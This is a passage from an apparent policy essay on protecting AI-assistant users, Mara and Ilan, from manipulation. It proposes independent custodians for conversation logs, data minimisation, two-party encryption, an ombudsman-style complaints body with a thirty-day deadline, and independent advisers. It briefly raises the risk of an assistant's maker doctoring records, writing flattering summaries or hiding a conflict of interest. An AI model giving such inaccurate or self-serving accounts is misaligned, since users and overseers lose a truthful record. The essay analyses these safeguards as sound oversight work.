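All these arrangements fail if the assistant's maker controls the evidence. The maker could alter the snapshot, write a flattering summary of the conversations, or discard the inconvenient ones. Mara could keep the evidence herself, but a manipulator might persuade her to delete it. A custodian with no stake in her decisions, such as a lawyer or a bank, could hold sealed, dated copies of the conversation logs and the statements of her values.

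But a record of what Mara has valued over ten years would also be very useful to anyone trying to manipulate her. An insurer, a divorce lawyer or a hostile government might want it too. The custodian should therefore hold only what the checks need, perhaps her views on money and family but nothing about her health or politics. Encryption could require two people, such as Mara and the custodian, to open the file together. Her friend could replace either of them in an emergency. Mara should always be able to see what the file contains.

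Mara may think a delay is unjustified, or her friend may think she is about to act under somebody's influence. Nobody with a stake in the outcome should judge these disputes. An independent complaints body could handle most of them, as ombudsmen do with complaints about banks, and a court could hear allegations of fraud or undue influence.

The complaints body should use the records to check whether the assistant disclosed its maker's interest, stayed silent during the wait and showed Mara an accurate history. It should not decide whether the cause deserves the money. It also needs a deadline, perhaps thirty days, after which Mara's wish goes ahead unless a court intervenes. Without a deadline, anyone who disliked her choice could turn a three-month delay into a permanent veto by appealing repeatedly.

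This system works best for people with a lawyer and a trusted friend. Ilan may have neither, and the people most dependent on an AI will often have nobody else to name. Someone would have to provide and pay for an independent adviser for him. If any of the money came from the assistant's maker, the maker could not be allowed to choose the adviser.
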